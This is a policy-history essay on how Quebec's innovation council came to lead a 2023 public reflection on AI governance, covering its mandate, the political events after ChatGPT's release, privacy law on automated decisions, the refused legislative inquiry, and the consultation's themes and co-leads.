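# How Quebec's innovation council was asked in 2023 to lead a public reflection on AI

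## Quebec's innovation council and AI policy before April 2023

On 27 April 2023, Pierre Fitzgibbon, Quebec's minister of economy, innovation and energy, gave the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (the Council) a mandate to lead a public reflection on how the province should govern artificial intelligence. Quebec had no law written for AI, and it had committed about $800 million of public money to building an AI sector since 2017. The reflection ended nine months later with the Council's *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI", 2024). The case is of interest outside Quebec because the government asked a body that exists to promote innovation to consider limits on AI.

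### What the Council is and whom it advises

Fitzgibbon announced the Council's creation on 10 December 2020, when he was minister of economy and innovation. In the Ministère de l'Économie et de l'Innovation's *Québec se dote d'un Conseil de l'innovation pour accompagner les entreprises* (2020), he said Quebec's challenge was to bring entrepreneurs and researchers closer together to produce innovation. The Council was to raise the economic and social returns on innovation in key sectors, spread know-how, and compare Quebec's performance with the best elsewhere. It took over the activities of an existing organisation, QuébecInnove. Sophie D'Amours, rector of Université Laval, became its chair. Five other members joined her that day, with more to follow. The five were Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, and four people from business or from organisations that help start-ups.

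The Council is a non-profit corporation under Part III of Quebec's Companies Act. A decree of 19 July 2023 in the province's official journal, the Gazette officielle du Québec (2023), gives its mission as stimulating innovation in Quebec's society and firms. It does this by advising the government and others, promoting an innovation culture, helping firms perform better, and providing data to inform decisions. These functions include no power to make rules, inspect companies or impose fines, so the Council could recommend a law on AI but not write one. The decree concerned a grant to the Council of up to $12 million over three fiscal years and cites the economy minister's power to make agreements with outside organisations. Public money therefore reached the Council through the minister who would decide what to do with its advice.

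On its English-language site, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec describes itself as "acting primarily as an advisory committee" whose members advise that minister on strategy. The National Assembly, Quebec's legislature, has no part in this arrangement. In *ChatGPT, qu'es-tu?*, a research note dated 26 April 2023, the day before the announcement, Houle (2023), an analyst in the Assembly's library, observed that the reflection would run alongside parliamentary business, whereas the British Parliament, for example, had set up special committees to consider the subject.

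The minister appointed Luc Sirois director general of the Council and chief innovator of Quebec (*innovateur en chef du Québec*) on the day the Council was created. As director general he headed an organisation with permanent staff, and as chief innovator he advised the minister on innovation. The person in charge of consulting Quebecers on AI was therefore already one of the minister's advisers. This gave the eventual recommendations a direct route to the minister, but it made independence from the government harder to claim. Sirois was still chief innovator in 2026, when a later economy minister, Jean Boulet, named him as a partner in his foreword to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'impact 2021-2026* (2026).

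The request for advice on governing AI came from Fitzgibbon, the minister responsible for economic growth, whose portfolio had expanded by the time of the mandate. *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), the press release from the Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie that announced the mandate, lists energy, regional economic development and the Montreal region among his responsibilities. Éric Caire, the minister of cybersecurity and digital affairs, was responsible for the government's own use of digital technology, and privacy law was a third, separate portfolio.

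### The merger with Forum IA Québec

AI became a formal part of the Council's work on 31 January 2023, less than three months before the mandate, when Forum IA Québec joined it. The Forum was founded in April 2020 to strengthen the province's AI sector. It had recommended ways for Quebec to do better in AI and brought the sector's organisations together around joint projects. It had also got Quebec included in the Global AI Index, a ranking by the media company Tortoise, and ran an online showcase that directed firms wanting to adopt AI to suppliers, tools and funding. In its announcement, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023) said the merger was meant to speed up the adoption of AI by companies and across Quebec society. Sirois said AI would become one of the pillars of the Council's work.

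After that, the Council was an obvious choice for the minister. It had the Forum's contacts and map of the sector, and experience with large consultations. It had helped prepare the province's innovation strategy, an exercise that drew 233 briefs. In November 2021, it organised a two-day event to help prepare the strategy, with more than 2,500 participants, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *The 2022-2027 Québec Research and Innovation Investment Strategy*.

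The same history is also a reason for doubt, because the Council had just taken on the task of getting more firms to use AI and now had to advise on where AI needed limits. The overlap extended to its staff. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle* lists Sirois, a strategic adviser on AI, and the director for "adoption of innovation and AI" as the Council's team for the working group on governance that followed.

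In its January release, the Council wrote of pursuing "an ambitious vision for the sector". On 4 May, a week after the mandate, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023) reused the sentence almost word for word but called the vision "both ambitious and responsible". The addition suggests that the Council was aware of the difficulty, though one adjective is weak evidence of a change of mind. The idea was not wholly new either, since the Forum's chief executive, Marie-Paule Jeansonne, had said in January that Quebec needed measures to make the spread of AI ethical and socially responsible.

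Quebec could also have asked the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, a government body that advises on ethical issues in science and technology, to lead the reflection. By the time of the innovation strategy, the Commission had spent several years working on the ethics of digital technology and large-scale data analysis. It had no mission to promote AI. Its president, Jocelyn Maclure, joined the reflection as one of the people the Council recruited to steer the work.

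### An AI policy built on investment

Quebec's AI policy started as industrial policy. In the mid-2010s Google, Microsoft, IBM, Samsung and Facebook opened subsidiaries or laboratories in Montreal, attracted by the research at Quebec's universities. In March 2017 the economy ministry committed $100 million over five years to develop the sector. It asked the Université de Montréal to form a committee, led by the university's rector and the business executive Pierre Boivin, to work out how to spend the money. The committee's spring 2018 strategy made twelve recommendations. Several dealt with attracting researchers, training workers, keeping start-ups in Quebec, giving the sector enough computing power and persuading more firms to use AI. Another proposed a permanent secretariat to coordinate the sector, a role similar to the one Forum IA Québec took on two years later.

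The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Investissements publics favorisant le développement et le déploiement responsables de l'IA* (2023) puts total provincial investment in AI at about $800 million, on top of $500 million that the federal government had invested in AI in Quebec since 2018. By far the largest provincial item is $402.1 million from the 2019–2020 budget for AI and supporting technology such as computing infrastructure. OBVIA, the observatory that studies the effects of AI on society, received $7.5 million, a little under 1% of the provincial total. Other items may also have paid for work on responsible AI, but the proportions strongly suggest that the province's priority was developing AI.

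According to the Council, the ministries ran few AI programmes themselves and mostly paid outside centres and institutes to do the work. Most of the money went to a small number of organisations. Some people criticised that concentration, but the Council thought it had produced organisations that understood the whole sector and could connect its parts. The ministry was following its usual practice when it asked an outside non-profit to lead the thinking on AI rules.

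By April 2023 the plan in force was the innovation strategy, SQRI2 (*Stratégie québécoise de recherche et d'investissement en innovation*), which the ministry had launched in May 2022. It provided more than $7.5 billion over five years, and its main objective was to cut the gap in business labour productivity with Ontario by at least half. As a means to that end, it allocated $217.2 million, just under 3% of the money, to AI measures, including $125 million in additional funding. The measures covered university research, the training of researchers, adoption projects in firms, AI start-ups and, last on the list, "consideration by businesses of the societal impacts of AI and digital technology". The strategy aimed for 10% of businesses to use AI, up from 6% in 2017–2019, but its goals for promising sectors included no comparable target for safe or responsible use. One of its twelve initiatives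 dealt with regulation, under the heading "Establish a regulatory environment conducive to innovation".

SQRI2 gave the Council practical work, all of it meant to support innovation. In its response to the launch, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2022) listed an innovation barometer, a service to direct firms to the right help, a network of certified innovation advisers, and two reviews of how Quebec funds research and development.

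The ethical side of Quebec's AI policy rested mainly on the Montreal Declaration for a responsible development of AI. The Declaration was launched at a forum in November 2017. People from the field and members of the public wrote it together, and the Université de Montréal published it in 2018. Under its principles, AI should serve the well-being of all sentient beings, respect people's autonomy and privacy, and promote fairness and solidarity. The principles also require prudence, care for the environment, democratic control and human responsibility for what AI systems do. Houle described the Declaration as non-binding and as one of the first pieces of the legal puzzle. Companies that signed it faced no penalty under it if they ignored it.

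The government had a separate strategy for AI in public administration, running from 2021 to 2026. It covered the government's own use of AI, not that of private companies. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Mesures clés 2024–2026* credits the strategy with a statement of principles, several guides and tools, and units for AI expertise and experimentation.

### The rules that already touched AI

The mandate concerned the *encadrement* of AI. The word comes from *cadre*, a frame, and means setting a framework around something. "Regulation" is too narrow a translation, because *encadrement* includes guidelines, technical standards and oversight as well as statutes. The minister who asked for advice on it was therefore not promising a bill. The Council's working group on governance relied on this wider sense when it argued that governing AI takes a range of tools, of which laws and regulations are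 only a part.

Quebec had no AI bill in 2023, though the working group noted that AI did not operate in a complete legal vacuum. The provisions closest to an AI rule were in privacy law, which Quebec had overhauled with Bill 64, now usually called Law 25. The bill, *An Act to modernize legislative provisions* (Québec Official Publisher, 2021), received assent on 22 September 2021 and amended both the Act that covers public bodies and the one that covers private firms. Its provisions took effect in stages. By April 2023, firms already had to have someone in charge of protecting personal information and to report serious data breaches. The rules on automated decisions would not take effect until 22 September 2023.

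According to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, the new section 65.2 applies to a public body only when four conditions are met: the body is making a decision about a person; the decision will affect that person, for example by refusing a grant or a job; the decision uses personal information; and the system decides alone, without any human intervention that makes a real difference.

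If all four answers are yes, the public body must tell the person that the decision was fully automated, no later than when it announces the decision. It must also let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision. On request, it must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. Before building such a system, it must assess the effects on privacy. The government also advises, but does not require, an algorithmic impact analysis to avoid bias.

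Private firms came under a similar duty to notify people of fully automated decisions. IAB Canada's industry guide, *Notification des traitements automatisés/intelligence artificielle* (2022), presented this as a new obligation meant to increase transparency. Fasken's *Act Respecting the Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector Annotated* gives the same date, 22 September 2023, for the changes to sections 12 to 14, which contain this duty. A further provision covers profiling, the use of personal information to assess things like a person's work performance, finances, health or behaviour. Under section 8.1 in the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec's *Loi sur la protection des renseignements personnels dans le secteur privé* (2023), a firm that uses technology able to profile people when collecting their information must tell them so beforehand and explain how to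 activate the function.

These obligations covered only a narrow part of AI. The automated-decision rule would not apply to a bank that let an employee make a genuine decision based on an AI score. It also would not apply to a chatbot that wrote a student's essay, because the chatbot makes no decision about anyone, though other parts of privacy law could still apply to the data it handled.

The federal government had gone further than Quebec in drafting rules for AI. Since 2019 a federal directive had required risk assessments for automated decision systems, but only in federal institutions. In June 2022 the government introduced Bill C-27, which contained an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and was at second reading in the House of Commons in March 2023. According to Houle's summary, the act would require those responsible for an AI system to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased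 results, and to publish information on its intended use and their precautions. It would ban uses that could cause serious harm and allow penalties of up to 5% of a company's gross global revenue. The bill died when prorogation ended the parliamentary session in January 2025.

Even if the federal Act had passed, Quebec would still have had much to do. Competition law and intellectual property are federal matters in Canada, while consumer protection and contract law belong to the provinces. Houle concluded that the Act would protect Quebecers from only part of the risk. The Council's working group later compared AI to the environment, which the constitution does not assign to either level of government alone, so the National Assembly could legislate on AI wherever it could connect the law to its own powers.

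## From ChatGPT to the minister's decision, March to June 2023

OpenAI, a Californian AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone could use it for free to get a summary, a poem or a recipe in seconds. Houle cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users two months after the launch, the fastest growth until then for an application of this kind. In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4, a stronger model that scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while the previous version had scored in the bottom 10%. Houle warned that the new model still produced misleading information and made reasoning errors.

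The political events that led to the mandate began almost four months after ChatGPT's release and took a single month.

### Universities and the pause letter

On 27 March, a month before Fitzgibbon acted, Pascale Déry, the minister of higher education, announced a one-day event for 15 May at which teachers, researchers, students and managers from colleges and universities would discuss the new tools. IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium, was to help run it. In the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), Déry justified the event by saying that applications like ChatGPT were disruptive and raised many questions, and that the government had to protect the quality of Quebec's degrees and research. Her initiative covered only higher education.

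Two days later several hundred people from AI and the wider technology industry published an open letter started by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. They asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. According to Mila (2023), the signatories believed that systems able to rival human intelligence could pose serious risks to society and humanity. They wanted laboratories to use the pause to develop protocols that would make such systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. The request did not cover GPT-4 or weaker systems, so it was narrower than the "pause in research" that some press reports later described.

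Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the letter. In Quebec, the most important signatory was Yoshua Bengio, founder and scientific director of Mila, the AI institute that grew out of a collaboration between the Université de Montréal and McGill University. Mila offered journalists a French version of the letter and held an online question session the same day. The province had spent years building an industry around its researchers, and the best known of them was now asking for a halt to the field's most advanced work. That probably made the subject harder for an economy minister to ignore.

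Mila was already interested in AI governance before the letter. In a press invitation on 17 March, *L'urgente nécessité d'une meilleure gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), it announced the 20 March launch of a book it had produced with UNESCO on the urgent need to govern AI. Bengio, one of the contributors, was to speak at the launch.

### The chatbot's question and the meeting at Mila

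On 6 April Frédéric Beauchemin, the Liberal opposition's innovation critic, asked Fitzgibbon a question about AI in the Assembly and said he had drafted it with ChatGPT. According to CTV News' *ChatGPT asks Quebec economy minister a question in parliament* (2023), a Canadian Press report, it was the first question asked in the chamber that a chatbot had written. Fitzgibbon answered that he would meet AI experts the following Wednesday because he wanted to think about an ethical framework for the technology. He had also invited representatives of the opposition parties.

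*Pierre Fitzgibbon*, the Assemblée nationale du Québec's index of the minister's interventions, has two entries on AI for that day, one under ethics and the other under business. Both include the word *encadrement*. The index lists no earlier intervention by him on AI in the chamber since the start of December 2022, so Beauchemin at least got the minister to address the subject there.

The meeting took place at Mila on 12 April. Mila (2023) described it as a roundtable at which Fitzgibbon and other government representatives talked with Bengio, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano and others about recent developments in AI and the need to govern it better. On the same visit, Fitzgibbon announced a three-year, $21 million grant to the institute. The money came from the innovation strategy and was meant to support research and training, and to speed up investment in AI and its adoption by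 companies.

In the press release on the grant, the Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie's *Intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), Fitzgibbon said that developing responsible AI was "essential to ensure its acceptability and integration into business". On this view, ethics and growth do not conflict, because firms and the public will adopt AI only if they trust it. The emphasis on business is unsurprising in an announcement of money for an innovation programme, but it is very different from the letter's focus on risks to humanity.

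Beauchemin attended and thanked the minister for the invitation. In the Parti libéral du Québec's *Déclaration du porte-parole de l'opposition officielle en matière d'innovation* (2023), issued that day, he said the experts had confirmed that Quebec needed a national public discussion on the future of AI. He also said the governing party, the Coalition Avenir Québec (CAQ), had to be transparent and let Quebecers "see, hear and understand" what the technology involved. He did not ask for a pause, saying Quebec was already a leader in AI and should stay on course while involving its people in the work.

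Fifteen days later, Fitzgibbon gave the Council its mandate. The Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie presented the decision as a result of the "non-partisan" meeting of 12 April. Fitzgibbon said that AI was gradually reaching every sector of society, so Quebec had to consider guardrails (*balises*) for developing and using it. Caire, the minister for digital affairs, called social acceptability a key condition for using AI in public administration, much as Fitzgibbon had spoken of acceptability for business. Fitzgibbon said the government would decide the next steps after the consultation.

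The announcement partly met Beauchemin's request, since it included public forums and a promise to publish what the expert groups and forum participants produced. Meanwhile, Bengio and Catherine Régis, who soon became one of the Council's co-leads, urged the adoption of the federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in a *La Presse* article, according to a summary dated 28 April on the website of a health research chair. They could also support a provincial reflection, but the federal bill was already before Parliament, while the Quebec government had only begun to ask what its own rules should cover.

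### Whether ChatGPT caused the mandate

ChatGPT's release and a famous scientist's warning about AI probably played some part in the minister's decision to order a consultation. The dates fit, but the evidence is stronger for some steps in this sequence than for others, and the announcement of 27 April mentions neither ChatGPT nor the pause letter.

Fitzgibbon had already set the date of the 12 April meeting and invited the other parties when he answered Beauchemin's question, so the question did not cause the meeting. It may have added to the pressure for something more public afterwards, though Fitzgibbon never said so.

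The letter is a better candidate. Fitzgibbon gave his answer in the Assembly only eight days after it was published, which is enough time to arrange a roundtable. But ministries seldom put together a $21 million grant in two weeks, so he may well have planned to visit Mila before the letter came out and added a discussion of governance later. Because of Mila's book launch, he could also have heard the case for governing AI from Bengio's institute without the letter. The public statements from April don't show whether his plans or the letter came first.

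ChatGPT very likely explains why the government took up the general governance of AI in the spring of 2023, and the evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. Déry named ChatGPT as a reason for her own event. Mila described the roundtable as a discussion of recent technological developments, at a time when GPT-4 was four weeks old. Houle put the chatbot in the title of her note. Without ChatGPT, it is hard to see why the government would have turned to governance that spring, since its innovation strategy had treated AI mainly as a matter of investment a year earlier. ChatGPT explains less about the form of the response, because a minister worried about chatbots could have chosen a bill, a parliamentary inquiry or a much narrower study.

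On 16 May, the day after Déry's event, two advisory bodies, the Conseil supérieur de l'éducation and the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, set up a joint committee on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) in colleges and universities. According to the Ministère de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie's *Intelligence artificielle en enseignement supérieur* (2023), the committee's task was to examine the benefits and risks of these tools for teaching, assessing students and training teachers. People in the sector had complained that they had no guidelines, and the committee planned to consult some of them directly.

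Maclure, the Commission's president, said that the benefits of generative AI looked uncertain and the risks of harm serious, a much more sceptical view than any Fitzgibbon had expressed. Maclure and Monique Brodeur, president of the Conseil supérieur de l'éducation, sat on the ten-member committee and also co-led the Council's reflection. Two other committee members were later among the experts the Council consulted. Both the Commission and the Council advise the economy minister.

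### The refused inquiry

The Liberals wanted the Assembly to hold its own hearings. The Committee on Labour and the Economy met on 7 June to decide whether to take up their request. According to the session's title, the proposed subject was the emergence of "GPT" technology and the upheavals it would bring to Quebec's labour market (Assemblée nationale du Québec, *Statuer sur la possibilité que la Commission se saisisse d'un mandat d'initiative*, 2023).

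Committees can start such inquiries without a government order, but their members have to agree. In April 2019, the health committee unanimously adopted one on the growing use of psychostimulants among children and young people with attention deficit disorder, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale du Québec. The CAQ was in power then too, and in 2023 it held a large majority in the Assembly, so the Liberals could not get their inquiry without its members' support.

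CTV News' *There will be no parliamentary commission on ChatGPT in Quebec* (2023), another Canadian Press report, states that the government refused to hold one. The Liberals accused the CAQ of a lack of transparency and said they wanted to hear from experts on the risks. Haroun Bouazzi, a member for the left-wing party Québec solidaire, called the refusal irresponsible, saying that people would lose jobs and that the technology posed risks for democracy. Fitzgibbon replied that the government was already consulting experts, including Bengio, and would make the results public.

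When the government side turned down hearings on 7 June, saying that a consultation was under way, most of that consultation had yet to start. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'activités final* (2024) lists eleven meetings between 12 May and 5 June, all between the Council and its co-leads. Several co-leads were AI experts, so consultation of a kind had begun. But the public call for contributions didn't open until 8 June, and the first workshops with a wider group of experts took place on 9 June.

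The Council's published list of people involved does not include Bengio. From Mila, it lists Pisano, who was a co-lead, and Benjamin Prud'homme, whom the Council consulted on Quebec's international role. Fitzgibbon's statement could still be true, since he spoke of the government's consultations in general and may have had in mind the April roundtable or private conversations that no list would record. But it was a weak answer to people who wanted to hear the experts for themselves, since private advice from Bengio to the minister would not let them do so.

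The Council's work covered both of Bouazzi's worries, with a theme on jobs and a workshop on democracy. The consultation had a much wider range of subjects than the inquiry the Liberals had proposed.

### Committee hearings and the Council's consultation

The main difference was who controlled the process. In an inquiry, government and opposition members choose the witnesses together, although a majority can keep the list short. For the reflection, the Council and the ministry set the six themes, and the Council recruited the co-leads and then selected the experts with them. The ministry therefore helped decide what the advice addressed to it would cover.

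Hearings are also normally public. An opposition member can press a company or an official who avoids a question, and anyone can check the exchange later in the Assembly's official record. The Council held its workshops by invitation and published notes on the discussions. Others could answer a questionnaire or attend a forum in November, where experts presented preliminary recommendations and took questions. The public had a say, but less opportunity to watch the experts disagree than hearings would have given them.

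At the end of an inquiry, the committee's members adopt a report to the Assembly. The government side would have had the votes to soften it. The Council worked out the recommendations with the co-leads in four sessions between late September and late November. Two Council staff members, Sarah Gagnon-Turcotte and Réjean Roy, were co-authors of the final report, and some co-leads also wrote separate reports on their themes. The Council delivered the final report to the ministry, not to the Assembly.

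The Council's method had the advantage of involving nearly 250 people in more than 25 meetings and workshops, and it could go into technical detail that a few days of hearings would hardly allow. But the government could have had both, with a committee questioning witnesses while the Council worked or taking up its recommendations afterwards. Opposition members had taken part in the discussion on 12 April, but the Council's list of people involved includes civil servants and no sitting member of the Assembly. The Assembly's index dates Fitzgibbon's next intervention on AI in the chamber to 6 February 2024, after the Council had submitted its report.

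## The goals, themes, leaders and timetable of the mandate

The Council reported to the ministry, so the terms of its work depended on the minister's request. Those terms appear in three texts from the first six weeks: the minister's press release of 27 April, the Council's release of 4 May, and the *Cahier de réflexion* (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2023), a booklet dated 4 June that explains the Council's method and suggests questions for each working group.

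Neither the ministry nor the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec seems to have published a mandate letter or a budget for the exercise, though the ministry's spending records may include a cost figure. In its final activity report, the Council credits six people from the consultancy Aviseo Conseil with strategic advice, and an events company and a public relations firm with help on the forum. The Council's July 2023 grant may have paid for some of this work.

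Without a mandate letter, the public knows the mandate only through press releases and the Council's own paraphrases. The date is also slightly uncertain. According to the minister's office, Fitzgibbon "made official" on 27 April a mandate that the government had already given. IVADO's *2022 2023 activity report* puts the decision in mid-April, "in the wake of this warning", meaning the pause letter. IVADO was close to these events, since Bengio was its scientific director and its head, Luc Vinet, became one of the co-leads. Its account strengthens the case that the pause letter influenced the minister, but it is a participant's view of the sequence, not a statement of the minister's reasons.

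### From "coordinate" to "lead"

In April, the office of Quebec's Minister of Economy, Innovation and Energy said the Council would "coordinate" (*coordonner*) a collective reflection to help define the issues AI raises, in order to ensure its ethical and responsible development and use. The results would inform the government's public policy decisions. The expert groups had a more ambitious objective, to "establish a framework" for responsible AI, though in practice the Council could only propose one.

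By June the Council was describing its task differently. According to the first page of the booklet, it had a mandate to "lead" (*diriger*) a non-partisan, transparent and inclusive reflection on the *encadrement* of AI, which would help define "the issues and opportunities". Most of the added words came from other parts of the April release, where Fitzgibbon had spoken of a non-partisan dialogue on *encadrement* and his office had called the consultation transparent and inclusive. The mention of opportunities was new, as was the use of *diriger* for the Council, since the April release had used that verb for the heads of the expert groups.

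This is thin evidence that the Council was enlarging its role and tilting the exercise towards promoting AI. On page 4 of the same booklet, the Council wrote that the ministry had asked it to "coordinate" the exercise. In October, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'activités préliminaire* (2023) kept *diriger* but replaced *opportunités* with *possibilités*, perhaps because some people in Quebec object to *opportunités* as an anglicism. The November forum booklet went back to *opportunités*, and the final report used a third verb, *mener*. The Council changed the words so often that it was probably not following a precise formula from the ministry. *Enjeux*, the French word for "issues", also means what is at stake, which can include gains.

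The new verb suited the Council's work, because by June the Council had chosen the co-leads and drafted notes to guide the groups, and the April release had already called the eventual recommendations the Council's. The word "opportunities" also fitted, since the themes announced on 4 May included public investment and Quebec's international role. None of this shows that the ministry changed its instructions between April and June.

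### What the government left open

Fitzgibbon promised to decide the next steps after the consultation, but he did not promise a bill, a formal reply to the recommendations or a date for one.

Whether AI needed rules at all was formally an open question. On 12 December 2023, Diane Poitras, president of the Commission d'accès à l'information, which enforces Quebec's privacy laws, told a House of Commons committee studying Bill C-27 that the questions before the Council included "whether it should be regulated and, if so, how it should be done", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Poitras was among the people consulted on governance. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023) marks her remarks as translated from French, and "regulated" may stand for *encadrer*. If so, the Council was asked whether Quebec needed a framework of any kind,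 which is a broader question than whether to pass a law.

The Council had been less neutral in June, when it said in the booklet's note on governance that a rigorous framework was required. It expected the group's values and principles to guide "the adoption of new legislative norms". The group could still prefer voluntary tools, because the note listed tax measures and professional codes of ethics as options alongside binding laws. But the Council was mostly asking what kind of rules Quebec should have.

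The three people quoted in the April release wanted somewhat different things from the exercise. Fitzgibbon stressed guardrails, while Caire said that AI, with the right framework, could be an essential tool for the state's digital transformation. Sirois wanted a vision "both responsible and ambitious" that would use AI for economic, cultural, social and environmental development. None of them named a specific harm that rules should prevent.

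### The six themes

The Council announced the six themes on 4 May. The June booklet has a framing note (*note de cadrage*) for each theme, with a mission, context and a list of possible questions. Two or three co-leads headed each theme. The *Cahier de participation* (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2023), the booklet for the Council's November forum, lists their posts.

| Theme | One question from the framing note | Co-leads |
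|---|---|---|
| Governance of AI | Which uses should Quebec ban, which should it allow under rules, and which should it encourage? | Sophie Larivière-Mantha, president of the professional order of engineers; Anne-Sophie Hulin, law professor at the Université de Sherbrooke |
| Public investment in research and business | Would more computing power or shared data be an especially useful investment? | Rémi Quirion, chief scientist and president of the province's research fund; Julien Billot, head of Scale AI, a Canadian innovation cluster; Luc Vinet, head of IVADO |
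| Use of AI by the state | How will AI affect health and education? | Kathy Malas, research and innovation director in a regional health network; Monique Brodeur, president of the Conseil supérieur de l'éducation; Robert Luong, senior data director at Hydro-Québec, the state-owned electricity company |
| Work and employment | Do job-assistance and income-support programmes suit people whose work AI disrupts? | Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, head of CIRANO, a research centre on organisations; Éric Gingras, president of the Centrale des syndicats du Québec, a union federation |
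| Other effects on society | How should Quebec monitor AI's effects on democracy, the environment, and arts and culture? | Lyse Langlois, head of OBVIA; Jocelyn Maclure, president of the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie; Sophie Fallaha, head of CEIMIA, a Montreal centre for international work on AI |
| Quebec's international role | Could Quebec help create new bodies, such as a "CERN of AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory? | Valérie Pisano, head of Mila; Catherine Régis, law professor at the Université de Montréal and co-chair of a working group of the Global Partnership on AI |

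The Council's most direct questions about rules are in the governance note. It asked whether industries such as finance or justice should have a certification process for algorithms, whether it should be voluntary or compulsory, and who would carry out the audits. It also asked how to check products before they reached the market, how to decide who was responsible when they caused damage, and whether Quebec needed an independent body to keep the framework consistent. The note's only question about federal law is how Quebec's rules fit with it.

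The Council gave more room to growth in other notes. The group on public investment had to examine whether subsidies led firms to make and use AI responsibly, but also whether Quebec's researchers had the resources for leading work. In its note on the state, the Council warned that AI could further marginalise vulnerable groups, and that purchasing rules, organisational culture and a shortage of specialists might be holding back experiments in government. For the international theme, it wrote that competition was fierce and that Quebec should influence international standards in ways that would benefit it, or at least help its organisations keep up. These commercial aims could conflict with strict rules at home.

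According to the booklet, the Council wrote the notes with the co-leads' support, though that support may have been uneven. The booklet is dated 4 June and already contains the note on AI's other effects on society, but the final activity report puts the first framing meeting on that theme on 5 June. The theme's co-leads could have commented earlier, at the general launch meeting on 12 May or in writing, but the dates suggest that the Council did much of the initial drafting itself.

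### Definitions and risks

For all six groups, the Council defined AI as the computer techniques that let a machine perform tasks that generally require intelligence, such as reasoning or learning. It took the wording from workshops that Canada's advisory council on AI had held to find a definition for the general public. The definition suits a consultation, but a law that used it would cover both an email filter and a system that helps diagnose cancer. To address this, the governance note suggests that technologies with different risks might need different rules.

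The booklet has two definitions of responsible AI, and the groups could use either. Marc-Antoine Dilhac of the Université de Montréal defines it as AI that people develop and deploy in a way compatible with the moral interests and fundamental rights of human beings. He cites the Montreal Declaration as a plausible account of those interests and rights. Mila and UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities, focus on the choices people make throughout a system's life cycle, which should respect values such as fairness, privacy and accountability. They treat the system's purpose as relevant but secondary.

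The two definitions would often lead to the same judgment, but Dilhac's focuses on how a system is used, while the Mila and UN-Habitat definition focuses on how it is designed. Suppose a city builds an accurate, secure and well-documented system to track people who attend protests. The system fails Dilhac's definition because its use violates rights. Under the Mila and UN-Habitat definition, a critic could still object, but less directly, by showing that the design failed to respect privacy or some other value. The governance group had to consider which uses to ban, so it could not easily treat purpose as secondary.

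After a page on the strengths of Quebec's AI sector, the booklet lists risks. The Council wrote that text generators like ChatGPT regularly make factual errors, and that there was a "major" risk they would contribute to disinformation campaigns against democracies. To illustrate the risks to privacy and dignity, it cited a Dutch government anti-fraud system that a court had ruled illegal. It gave cases of predictive systems discriminating against excellent pupils from schools with weak reputations, low-income job applicants, and racialised people in the justice system. It also warned that a single model could produce as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their life cycles, and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that automation by AI could affect two-thirds of current jobs, though not necessarily eliminate them.

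The Council did not mention loss of human control over AI or catastrophic risk in the booklet, although the pause letter had raised both about two months earlier. It did not mention the letter either. It named Bengio once, as the founder of Mila, to illustrate Quebec's international standing.

One plausible reason to leave these risks out is that Quebec could regulate a hospital or an insurer that used AI, but had little control over how a Californian laboratory trained its most powerful models. That reason is weaker for the international theme, where the Council asked how Quebec could help shape global rules. The groups could have raised the subject, because every framing note ends with a statement that its questions are not exhaustive and may change.

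The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec later gave the letter much more prominence. The summary of its final report begins with experts' alarm at the "uncontrolled development" of AI and the call for a moratorium before turning to the mandate. "Uncontrolled" could equally mean development without rules or machines that escape human control. The Council then lists the government's concerns as governance, ethical principles, liability and environmental impact.

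### How four leaders became fifteen

On 27 April the minister's office named Quirion, de Marcellis-Warin, Billot and Larivière-Mantha as heads of expert groups and said the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec would soon announce others. A week later the Council confirmed ten leaders, adding Brodeur, Langlois, Maclure, Malas, Pisano and Régis. It was still recruiting and planned to have twelve, two per theme. By the June booklet there were fifteen, with three each for public investment, use by the state and other effects on society. Fallaha, Gingras, Hulin, Luong and Vinet were the last to join.

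The Council states in the forum booklet that it selected the co-leads. But the minister's office had announced four of them before the Council published anything about the exercise, so the office must at least have accepted those names. Sirois wrote in the booklet that it had seemed natural to run the reflection with leaders from different parts of society. He was also part of the group, listed in the October report as a member of the committee in charge and assigned to every theme.

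The first four leaders came from research funding, research on organisations, an AI industry cluster and a professional order, which supervises a regulated occupation. None of them headed an organisation devoted to ethics or to AI's social effects. Maclure and Langlois, who did, were added on 4 May. Gingras, the only union leader, was not on the list that day, although work and employment was already one of the themes. The order in which the leaders were named may only reflect who accepted first, so it is weak evidence of the minister's priorities.

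Five of the fifteen final co-leads ran organisations devoted to AI: Billot, Vinet, Pisano, Fallaha and Langlois. Langlois's observatory studies AI's effects on society, while Billot's cluster aims to get AI adopted. Another five came from public bodies, including a hydroelectric utility and a health network that were potential users of AI. Hulin, Régis and de Marcellis-Warin were academics, and the other two co-leads came from a professional order and a union. No co-lead worked for a private company that sold AI or represented a consumer or civil-liberties group.

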